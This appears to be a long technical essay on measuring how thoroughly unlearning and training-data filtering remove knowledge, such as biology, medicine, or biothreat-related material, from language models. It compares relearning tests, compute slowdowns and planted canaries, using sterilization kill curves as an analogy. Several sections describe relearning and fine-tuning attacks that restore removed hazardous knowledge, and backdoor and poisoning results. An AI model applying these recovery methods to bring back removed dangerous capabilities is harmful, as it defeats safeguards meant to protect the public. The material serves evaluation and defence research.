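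Researchers measure relearning by fine-tuning each model on text from the forget domain and counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) it needs to match the original model. Shilov and colleagues did this after trying to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The version treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens, and a version trained on strictly filtered data needed 92 million. If the strictly filtered model stands in for one never trained on biology, the ratio is 0.14.

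The surviving share is 1 minus the ratio. After RMU, relearning still took 86% fewer tokens than in the strictly filtered model, so the surviving share is 86%, a reduction of 0.07 logs. After a weaker filter, relearning took 85 million tokens, a saving of 8%, or a reduction of 1.1 logs. The token counts are rounded to the nearest million, so they can't show a saving much below 1%, and the largest measurable reduction is about two logs. The strictly filtered model is also an imperfect stand-in, because its filter removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, which may slow the relearning of biology.

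The result also depends on how well the tester trains the model. A learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another and make it look resistant to relearning. For each model, Rathi and Radford choose the setting that reaches the original model's level in the fewest steps. Lee and colleagues run several settings and keep the strongest result.

Some researchers instead report the gap between accuracy after relearning and accuracy just after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cautions that this gap is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies. A method that goes from 60% to 70% has a smaller gap than one that goes from 30% to 65%, although it leaves more knowledge both before and after relearning. The study therefore compares saved model versions with nearly identical accuracy just after unlearning.

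**Compute slowdown.** Rathi and Radford estimate how much less computing effort would have produced an equally ignorant model from unfiltered data. They train a series of models of increasing size on unfiltered text and plot their loss on medical articles against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. They then train a model on filtered data, measure its medical loss, and read off the compute at which the unfiltered series would have had the same loss. For their largest model, filtering individual tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000×, while filtering whole documents gave about 30×. (Their formula is the inverse of the one in the table, so it gives 1/7,000.)

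Shilov and colleagues report that their method slows training on general knowledge by 6%. If that percentage is the share of compute wasted, a 95% slowdown means training takes 20 times as much compute, and a 99% slowdown means it takes 100 times as much.

### Why a compute slowdown is not a survival probability

On a logarithmic scale, 7,000× is about 3.8 and 30× is about 1.5. These are logs of effort, though they look like log reductions, and 3.8 is far more than the other measures can show. A process that delivers 3.8 log reductions to items with one spore each leaves about one item in 6,000 contaminated and the rest clean. By contrast, after a 7,000× slowdown the model still has some medical knowledge, and the figure describes how much.

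To estimate that amount, we can assume that developers increase training data in proportion to model size, so that compute grows with the square of the size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model with a 7,000× slowdown then predicts medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter unfiltered model that was trained on medical articles. With a 30× slowdown, it does about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained on such articles.

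The loss changes much less than the compute. Rathi and Radford describe it as a power law, loss ∝ compute^(−*α*), where *α* is now the slope of the curve. If *α* were 0.1, cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 would multiply the loss by 2.4. The flatter the curve, the larger the slowdown for the same change in loss.

Slowdowns also can't be added together the way the log reductions of successive sterilization steps can, so a developer has no basis for adding 3.8 logs from filtering to one log from unlearning. The slowdown from the same filtering method grew with model size, which is like a spore's D-value depending on the size of the syringe.

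A model that had read no medical text would still predict part of a medical article from its general knowledge of English, so its slowdown would be large but finite. Without knowing the size of that slowdown, nobody can tell whether 7,000× is close to complete removal.

Loss is also easy to inflate. A model that gives a few medical words a probability near zero will have a very high loss whenever one appears, even if little other knowledge has been removed. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their experiments on removing Spanish from a model trained on two languages. They trained a small adjustment to the word probabilities before measuring the loss.

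### The never-trained model as the zero point

Growing bacteria in broth and relearning in a model both amplify what is left. A bacterium that divides every half hour becomes more than 16 million cells in 12 hours, so a single survivor can turn a clear tube cloudy. If there are no survivors, the tube stays clear however long the technician waits. "Clean" can therefore be defined without comparison to a second tube, although laboratories include controls to catch mistakes.

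Relearning has no natural zero, because a model never trained on the removed knowledge also improves, but more slowly. With enough text, every model reaches the original's level, so a long enough test hides any knowledge that remains. A tester should therefore compare the models at several points during relearning, as Lee and colleagues did after 40 and 500 steps.

Comparing the models only before relearning isn't enough. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary model to imitate an "oracle", their name for the never-trained model, until the two models' outputs were practically the same. The imitator still relearned the unwanted skill much faster than the oracle did. A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned the skill at about the oracle's pace.

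What a removal experiment measures is therefore a difference. If *P* is performance after a fixed amount of relearning, the surviving share is

*s* = (*P*ᵤ − *P*₀) / (*P*ₒ − *P*₀)

for the unlearned (u), never-trained (0) and original (o) models, and the log reduction is −log *s*. Suppose the original scores 80%, the never-trained model 30% and the unlearned model 35%. The share is 5/50, or one log. With 157 questions, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 30% is about five points, as large as the difference itself. Even if the unlearned and never-trained models both truly score 30%, it takes about 450 questions each to support one log and about 45,000 to support two.

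Unlearned models can fall on either side of this zero. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compares relearning in unlearned and retrained models. After the same relearning, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on images of handwritten digits, and more on photographs of faces. For the digits, *s* is negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

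Some other scales take the same reference and put zero elsewhere:

- *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses a ratio of how often an unlearned and a retrained model still classify slightly altered forget examples correctly. A value above 1 indicates residual knowledge.
- *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an "Anamnesis Index" based on relearning time, which is near 1 for effective unlearning and far below 1 if information remains.
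- Lee and colleagues set 0 at a merely suppressed model and 1 at a model trained on filtered data. A score of 0.9 on their scale closes 90% of the gap between those two, which is not the same as removing 90% of the knowledge.

A negative residue isn't necessarily evidence of removal, because it may come from chance or from a method that makes the weights hard to train. Deeb and Roger list the second problem among their objections to relearning time, along with the lack of a reliable baseline. Microbiologists have a similar problem with products such as antibiotics, which can stop survivors from growing in the broth, and they check for it by adding a few live organisms to see whether they grow. A developer could fine-tune the unlearned model on some harmless subject that was also missing from its training. If the model learns that subject slowly too, its slow relearning of the forget domain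 is weak evidence of removal. A method that slows learning only in the forget domain would still pass this check.

The reference model must be clean. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from text its developers thought they had left out. The reference model's size and training also need to match the original model's. In their language experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, but trained the oracle, their reference model, only on the English, so it had half as much training. In their arithmetic experiment, they replaced the missing material with other text. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different zero points. Because training involves chance, one reference model is also only one sample.

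Deeb and Roger's split into *T* and *V* avoids much of this and comes closest to sterile broth. A never-trained model should stay at chance on *V* after training on *T*, so the tester can retrain for longer without teaching the answers. However, the test finds hidden facts only if training on *T* uncovers them, just as a sterility test finds only organisms that can grow in its medium.

They also define complete removal without reference to a never-trained model. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the true answer and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero, meaning that the weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. Testing cannot confirm this, just as it cannot confirm the absence of any viable organism.

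### Knowledge that comes back after release

A syringe's sterile label applies only while the package is unopened. Once the wrapping is torn, the syringe can pick up new organisms, however well it was sterilized. A released model can likewise regain removed knowledge from further training, documents in its prompt, or a search tool. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a subject filtered from its training data from a few examples supplied by a search tool. They also cite earlier work in which document filtering did not protect against such attacks.

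Knowledge that reappears in a model after unlearning may have survived the process rather than come from new data. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data, and recovery was stronger when the new data overlapped more with the forgotten material. If the new data contained none of the biosecurity facts, the recovered knowledge counts as a survivor, not as later contamination. Applying the same fine-tuning to a model never trained on the biosecurity material would distinguish the two cases, since that model would gain the knowledge only if the new data supplied it.

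Knowledge can also survive outside the model, as contamination can in a product's packaging. Xu and colleagues describe an audit of assistants that keep notes on past conversations. After the auditors deleted the original records but not the summaries made from them, about a fifth of the planted test strings could still be extracted in the worst case. In another system, a medical assistant, deletion removed the targeted entries from memory, yet the model still answered 73% of the questions about them.

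The claim therefore has to define its package by stating which weights it covers, which tools and stored documents they are used with, and what further training would void it. Xu and colleagues ask for a new test after every change, including fine-tuning, merging with another model and rebuilding a search index. They also want the original removal request to state which reintroductions are allowed, because some are deliberate. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and retrain a copy on the missing material for vetted users. If anyone can download a model's weights, any user can open the package by retraining the model or giving it new tools or documents, and the developer will not know who has.

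## Measuring removal curves in language models

The closest equivalents to a kill curve for language models cover at most about three logs, compared with the eight that Richards and colleagues measured for nitrogen dioxide. Researchers either vary the strength of a removal procedure or apply one procedure to models of different sizes, then test how much knowledge comes back. Most use small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine or a second language. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show a dangerous ability.

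### Unlearning a trained model

A model can appear to know nothing about a subject after unlearning and still relearn it quickly. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU, the model's loss on medical text started at 10.73, three times that of a filtered model, which was trained on text without medical tokens. Guessing at random among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.5, so the RMU model had apparently lost even the ordinary English in medical articles. But its loss fell steeply within the first few steps of fine-tuning on medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed only a thirteenth as much medical text as the filtered model to catch up with an untreated one. Judging by the loss straight after treatment would therefore have wrongly ranked RMU above filtering.

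More unlearning doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant to attack. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, plotted 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker trains the model on other facts from the same subject. For each run, Sondej and Yang recorded the model's accuracy on WMDP questions when its loss on general text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack usually restored the accuracy lost after that point, but raised it no higher than the recorded level.

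In such a run, the curve of survivors measured right after treatment would fall steadily with dose, but the curve measured after the attack would fall only until the 0.1% point and then go flat. For older methods the curve goes flat almost immediately, since none of those Sondej and Yang compared cut accuracy by more than one percentage point before reaching the threshold.

They found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held. A threshold chosen this way will fit the runs used to choose it, so new runs would be a better test. Another of their results is consistent with the threshold, though. When they kept running their own method until general loss had risen by 1%, it gained very little.

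They attribute this to facts sharing most of their internal machinery. When they pushed a model away from "The capital of France is Paris", the same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker's training text also uses the shared machinery, so training on it repairs what the unlearning broke. Their method, CIR, removes the patterns of activity common to many texts from each update before changing the weights, so the update mainly affects what is specific to the unwanted fact.

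On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack more than 30 times as much as the best older method did. This is a ratio of two drops in accuracy, not a log reduction. If one method lowers accuracy by one point and another by 30, the ratio is 30 however much knowledge is left. The test sets had 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, so even a score exactly at chance would support a claim of only about one log.

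Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate an oracle that had never been trained on the knowledge to be removed. The imitator would have passed any test of outputs, yet it relearned the knowledge faster than the oracle learned it at every learning rate they tried, both on Korean with a 100-million-parameter model and on multiplication and division. A removal curve based on outputs can therefore reach the bottom while the weights still hold a good deal of the knowledge.

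### Mixing noise into the weights

UNDO, the noise method from the same study, comes closest to a graded dose. Lee and colleagues tried eleven settings of α, the mixing share, from 0.1 to 0.8. They repaired each model by distillation until it had recovered 95% of its performance on the material to keep, or had gone through the training data once. They ran the experiment with five random seeds and scored each result on their robustness scale from 0 (merely suppressed) to 1 (trained on filtered data).

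Higher α made models more robust in both tasks. In the Korean task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent on repair. In arithmetic, it rose faster at first and then more slowly. The shape of the curve depends on whether the dose is compute or α. At α = 0.2, the Korean model relearned noticeably more slowly, while the arithmetic model needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. Compute is a poor measure of dose because Lee and colleagues did not set it in advance, and it depended on how long each model took to recover.

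If robustness rises in proportion to compute, and we treat the missing part of the robustness score as the share of knowledge that survives, the kill curve gets steeper instead of staying straight, and it reaches zero survivors at a finite dose of compute. Half the compute needed for full robustness leaves half the knowledge, a reduction of 0.3 logs. At 90% of the compute a tenth is left (one log), and at 99% a hundredth (two logs). Six logs would require 99.9999% of the compute, which no experiment could distinguish from 100%. Differences between random seeds probably hide everything beyond about one log.

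At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This is a good result for a developer who can't label everything, but it shows only that the two models were indistinguishable in this test, which is weak evidence when the scale covers such a small range.

The evidence from a larger model is less clear. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 without noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. The treated models relearned the WMDP material more slowly, but their score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by almost 5% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since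 they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as its original training used.

### Filtering at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages in which a classifier had marked the medical tokens. They either let the model read those tokens without learning to predict them ("masking") or replaced them with a placeholder ("removal"). For comparison, they also trained models on data with whole medical documents dropped. At the largest size, the token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

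The growth of the compute slowdown with model size fits the power law that links loss to training compute *C*. Suppose the loss on medical text is proportional to *C*^(−*q*) without filtering and to *C*^(−*r*) with it, where *r* is smaller than *q* because filtered models improve more slowly at medicine. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

slowdown ∝ *C*^(1 − *r*/*q*)

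This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If filtering halved the slope, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the slowdown tenfold. A developer could in principle measure such a line on small models and extend it to a large one, much as a sterilization engineer extends a kill curve. But the line shows how one fixed filter performs as the model grows, so it can't be used to predict how much more knowledge a stronger filter would remove.

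The 7,000× figure for token removal also seems to be outside the measured range. It corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which would have used about an eighth of the compute of the smallest model in the series. Unless Rathi and Radford also trained smaller unfiltered models, they extrapolated the line by almost a log. The 30× figure for document filtering is well inside the range.

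They warn that the trend might reverse, because a large enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

#### Errors in the labels

To find out how much the classifier's mistakes matter, the researchers flipped some of its labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the data filtered with those labels. The slowdown followed a power law in the error rate, so each tenfold cut in errors multiplied the slowdown by the same factor, just as each further D-value of exposure time kills the same share of spores. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but made little difference when they were already bad.

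However, the measured range is short. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and at 50% the labels would be no better than coin flips, so the useful range covers a factor of less than five, or about 0.7 logs. The power law also predicts an infinite slowdown for a filter that makes no errors, whereas a never-trained model has a finite one. The line therefore has to flatten somewhere below 11%, and they had no data in that region, which is the one that matters for a strong claim.

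Masking that began after 40% of training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. By then the model had read 40% of the medical text, so even a perfect filter could reduce the total it read by only 0.4 logs. Filtering the same amount of text evidently has a different effect early in training than late, whereas a minute at 121 °C counts the same at any point in a steam cycle.

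### Does removing 99% of the text remove 99% of the knowledge?

Filtering out 99% of the text in a domain probably removes much less than 99% of a model's knowledge of it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They compared a perfect filter with one that missed 1% of the Spanish text, or about 7 million of 720 million tokens. The model trained with the 99% filter predicted Spanish better than the one that had seen none, and the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few stories.

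The first examples of a subject teach a model far more than later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that skill in Spanish rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in text, from nothing at 10,000 tokens to full skill at 720 million, a range of 4.9 tenfold steps. A filter that removes 99% of the Spanish text leaves 7.2 million tokens, which is 2.9 steps above the starting point, so the model keeps 59% of the skill. The two-log reduction in text reduces skill by only about 0.2 logs. A filter that misses one token in a thousand would still leave 38% of the skill.

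A classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much knowledge its filter removes. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, than their token classifier (0.94 compared with 0.89). Yet the token filter produced a slowdown more than 200 times larger. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, and a document filter that correctly keeps a mostly non-medical document also keeps any medical passages in it.

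A filter that misses a fixed percentage of medical text lets more of it through as the training data grows. If a tenth of the text were medical and a filter missed 1% of it, a 61-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens would read 1.2 million medical tokens, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 billion tokens would read 36 million. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need ever more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data, which found that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. Their conclusion conflicts with Rathi and Radford's finding that the same kind of filter works better on larger models. Poisoned documents are crafted to have an effect, so the research on them may be weak evidence about ordinary medical text that a filter missed. But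 the measured trend stops at 1.8 billion parameters, and neither result settles what happens far beyond that.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is meant to tolerate the text that a filter misses. They reserve a small group of the model's internal units for the forget domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain can change only those units. The model learns from some clearly unrelated text with the reserved units switched off, and from the rest, including any mislabelled text, in the usual way. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

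The method relies on mislabelled text updating mainly the reserved units, because these already handle the subject. Measurements of the weight updates supported this, as Spanish stories changed mostly the reserved units even when the researchers lifted all restrictions.

They then measured how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, the closest these experiments come to counting survivors. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens. This let them convert any model's loss on Spanish into the amount of Spanish text that would produce it in an ordinary model. An SGTM model that had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For the 64-million-parameter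 model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

Compared with all 720 million Spanish tokens, 965,000 is a reduction of 2.9 logs, the longest range in these experiments. However, Shilov and colleagues measured the loss before any relearning, so they may have missed suppressed knowledge, and for this experiment they skipped their usual correction for inflated losses. Both choices would make the leakage look smaller than it is.

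The relearning test on Wikipedia included SGTM and used models with 254 million parameters. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 fine-tuning steps to match the original model's loss on biology, compared with 325 for the weaker filter and 50 for RMU. By this measure, SGTM left no more knowledge than strict filtering did. But all four figures are multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers checked the loss only every 25 steps. If so, the test could not detect a difference smaller than about 7%, so it could show at most a little over one log of reduction.

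### A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text filtered to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. Their weak filter did the same in the main training set, but in the last 50 billion tokens it dropped only the flagged documents that a classifier also judged risky.

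O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss of general ability. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and no defence the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

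This is strong evidence that filtering outlasts unlearning in a model of useful size, but it doesn't provide a removal curve. The two filters differ only in the last tenth of the training data, so the dose varies little. The unfiltered model answered only 50% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, 25 points above chance. If a tenth of that knowledge survived filtering, the score would be 2.5 points above chance, and if a hundredth survived, it would be 0.25 points above.

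The attack was also small compared with the treatment. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main training set, and the attack put back 300 million, less than 1% of that amount. The result therefore sets a lower limit on the model's resistance, much as a half cycle with no survivors sets a lower limit on the kill.

### Training against the removed text

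In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the most medical 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, which raised the model's error on them. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, an archive of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

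The middle columns of the table give these counts in millions of tokens. The last column is DETER's count divided by the number of tokens the model was originally trained on, about 20 per parameter.

| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering | DETER as share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
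| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1× | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1× | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5× | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4× | 0.010% |

The advantage over filtering grows with model size, but too unevenly to extrapolate to larger models. From each size to the next, it rose by a third, then more than tripled, then rose by half. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression steps at the largest size, so the dose in the last row is not quite the same as in the others. They trained only one model per setting, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

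The last column, however, shows that undoing DETER was no harder at a billion parameters than at a hundred million, relative to the amount of training the model received. By the same measure, filtering alone became about ten times easier to undo, which accounts for much of DETER's growing advantage. Even the absolute amount of training needed is small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. At 7,000 tokens per paper, 2.09 million tokens is about 300 papers.

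They also varied the strength of the suppression steps, which gives a true dose-response curve at three model sizes. Stronger steps at first made the models harder to fine-tune on medicine, with little loss of general performance. Then the benefit levelled off while general performance kept falling. The plateau was higher for larger models. At each size, the strongest setting was about two and a half times the weakest, or 0.4 logs, so the curve flattens within a short range of doses.

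One comparison also shows how misleading the loss before fine-tuning can be. Training software adjusts each update using running averages of past ones. In a 113-million-parameter model, Glarou and Jaggi compared sharing these averages between the ordinary and suppression steps with keeping them separate. The loss on medical papers was 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's with shared averages, but only 0.47 higher with separate ones. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two models were almost equally hard to fine-tune on medicine, needing 1.62 and 1.66 times as much training as a model made by filtering alone.

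It isn't clear that DETER's resistance comes from having less medical knowledge. The filtered model had already been trained without the most medical fifth of the text, and DETER made it up to 20 times slower to learn medicine. The suppression steps may have removed what the model learned from medical passages in the remaining documents, or they may have left the weights in a state from which medicine is hard to learn, much as drug residue in a sterility test can keep surviving microbes from growing in the broth. Glarou and Jaggi leave this to future work. The size of the effect also depends on the test. DETER needed about nine times as much text as token filtering to catch up on PubMed papers, but the two were level on medical exam questions after fine-tuning on 0.08% as much text as the original training.

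### Comparing results between laboratories

Two laboratories that measure the D-value of the same spores under the same conditions should get similar results. So far, the cost of relearning varies enormously between experiments, even for similar treatments:

| Experiment | Parameters | Treatment | Forget-domain text needed to undo it | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Document filtering | 85 million tokens | 2.3% |
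| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | RMU | 13 million | 0.35% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1,030 million | Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1,030 million | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | Still resistant at 300 million | Still resistant at 0.05% |

Document filtering took 850 times as much text to undo in one experiment as in another. The most likely reason is that the groups measured recovery differently. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested their models on Wikipedia, so the filtered model had to learn the same biology articles that the unfiltered model had learned from. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine mainly from web pages, but they tested it on research papers. A filtered model that reads a few papers quickly picks up their style and vocabulary,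 which lowers its loss on other papers even if it learns little medicine, so it can reach the threshold easily. O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery by answers to questions, where style helps much less.

Results also differ between groups that used nearly the same design. Glarou and Jaggi took their model sizes, training text and fine-tuning test from Rathi and Radford. Undoing token removal took nearly nine times as much text as undoing document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, but 2.2 times as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model is a little over half the size of Rathi and Radford's, and the two groups used different classifiers and removed different amounts of text. Any of these could explain the fourfold difference, but neither group varied them one at a time at that size.

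## Choosing the hardest knowledge to remove as the test case

Sterilization laboratories avoid much of this disagreement by testing with the same few kinds of spore. Each carrier holds a known number of spores with a known resistance. The spores don't make people ill, and a technician can put them where the sterilizer works worst, such as the far end of a narrow tube. Resistance matters most, because spores that die too easily give false assurance, as manufacturers learned from prions and *Pyronema*.

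To test a removal procedure in the same way, a developer needs knowledge with these properties. The obvious candidate is a canary, an invented fact that the developer plants in the training text and later tries to extract from the model.

### How much planted knowledge the model holds

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, inserting book passages, test questions and made-up biographies between the ordinary documents. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts that appeared zero times serve as controls, since a model can only guess at them. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the inserted texts.

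A carrier labelled with a million spores holds about a million spores, but a model doesn't necessarily learn every fact in its training data. Wei and colleagues found that a model remembers a text better if it appears once in a small corpus than once in a large one, and that it can forget texts that appear only early in training.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite draft emails into versions that contained four-digit codes. When the draft included the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it without the draft, even after many repetitions. When the draft omitted the code, the model had to produce it from the sender's details, and later recall could become reliable.

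Whether a planted code left a trace also depended on the other codes in the run. In one model, codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when the same run contained codes repeated up to 64 times, but no trace when every code appeared only twice. A few late appearances could also leave a stronger trace than many early ones. A developer therefore has to test the model by questioning it before the removal and count only the facts it can recall.

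Four-digit codes have a big advantage over multiple-choice questions because a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries instead of once in four. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ranked the true code among all 10,000 by how likely the model found each one. The exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ *r*, where *r* is the true code's rank, so it is 13.3 at the top rank and 3.3 at rank 1,000. This ranking can reveal a faint trace of the code in a model that never states it.

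### Which knowledge resists removal most

The best-supported predictor of resistance to removal is how often the knowledge appeared in training. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing one group of biographies ten times as often as the rest. They then used gradient ascent on question-and-answer pairs to remove facts such as each person's employer. Scores on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. When asked to complete the biographies instead, the model scored about 20 points higher on the frequent group than on the rare one. Larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies.

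They also tested OLMo-7B, an open model with public training text, on real facts such as capital cities. The frequent facts had appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. After unlearning, the model kept more of the frequent facts, and where its answers got worse, its performance on a true-or-false version of the question stayed above 99% of the original level. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency also strongly predicts recall before removal, in many languages. Counting mentions in the training text therefore gives a rough estimate of the starting load and its resistance to removal.

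It is less clear whether knowledge closely tied to other knowledge is harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that models recalled such facts more often before unlearning, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. They report that unlearning reverses the relationship, which would make well-connected facts easier to suppress. They tested only two unlearning methods, on facts about Harry Potter and US senators.

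The ranking also changes with the removal method. Qian and colleagues asked for the same kind of fact with different types of question and measured how much of the original accuracy each method removed. Answering an elimination question means ruling out every alternative but one, and answering a backward question means reasoning from a false consequence to a false premise. The table shows the percentage of accuracy removed from Llama 3.1 8B.

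| Method | Direct question | Elimination | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 33% | 89% |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that learning produced) | 59% | 35% | 28% |
| RMU | 22% | 81% | 11% |
| PALU (makes the first tokens of an answer less certain) | 21% | 79% | 15% |

Elimination questions were the hardest to suppress with gradient ascent but among the easiest with RMU. An indicator that is hard to remove with one method may therefore be easy to remove with another. Manufacturers have the same problem with spores, so they test radiation sterilization with a different species than they use for steam.

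Even the settings of a single method can change the result. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* reports that RMU clearly beat a rival method at one learning rate and lost to it by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. So a measurement of how strongly knowledge resists one removal procedure is evidence about that procedure only.

### Whether planted facts are tough enough

Most of the evidence on planted facts concerns facts added by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU and MUSE, two common unlearning benchmarks, test only knowledge that researchers added this way. Such facts are probably weak indicators, because they fade faster under unlearning than knowledge from the original training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, knowledge of invented people and landmarks collapsed during the first pass through the forget data.

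Whether knowledge from the original training is harder to remove than fine-tuned knowledge depends partly on the method. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that techniques for editing individual facts did better on knowledge from the original training, while basic unlearning methods did better on fine-tuned knowledge. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) also reports good results on knowledge from the original training. However, its method steers the model's internal activity towards the state it has when a prompt is harmful or impossible to verify, so it may suppress the knowledge rather than remove it.

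Planting facts during the original training should narrow the gap. But a text repeated 256 times word for word still differs from a subject that thousands of authors discuss in their own words. *DUSK* (2025) tested removal methods on both word-for-word recall and questions about facts found only in the removed documents, and the models largely continued to answer the questions. Identical copies may therefore mainly test rote recall. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) cautions that random strings may not represent the documents that language models really memorize. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted canaries in the original training at 1, 4 and 16 repetitions, and found that leakage depended on the kind of secret as well as the number of repetitions.

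None of these studies shows that planted facts are as hard to remove as a broad subject. So a model that loses all its planted facts may still hold much of the knowledge the developer cares about.

### Marking genuine data

Privacy research has found the same weakness. Several schemes use a backdoor to verify that a company has removed a user's data from a model. The user adds altered samples that teach the model a telltale response, then checks whether the response has gone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, argue that this works only if the company retrains without any of the user's data. With approximate unlearning, accuracy drops much faster on the altered samples than on the genuine ones, so the backdoor can disappear while the genuine data still influences the model.

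Their alternative, model seeding, marks the genuine samples:

1. The user writes a secret seed, such as an index number, into their own images by changing a few pixels. The labels stay the same.
2. The company trains the model on its normal task and, at the same time, on encoding each whole image, including the seed.
3. The user trains a separate verifier to recognise the seed in the model's outputs.
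4. After the company claims to have unlearned the images, the verifier should no longer find the seed.

If a seed is present, the scheme must detect it with probability at least 1 − ε^(−*N*), where ε is greater than 1 and *N* sets the size of the seed. For example, with ε = 2 and *N* = 20, the scheme could miss the seed about once in a million checks. This limits the chance of missing the seed before removal, but not the chance that data survive removal. A larger seed is also easier for the company to spot.

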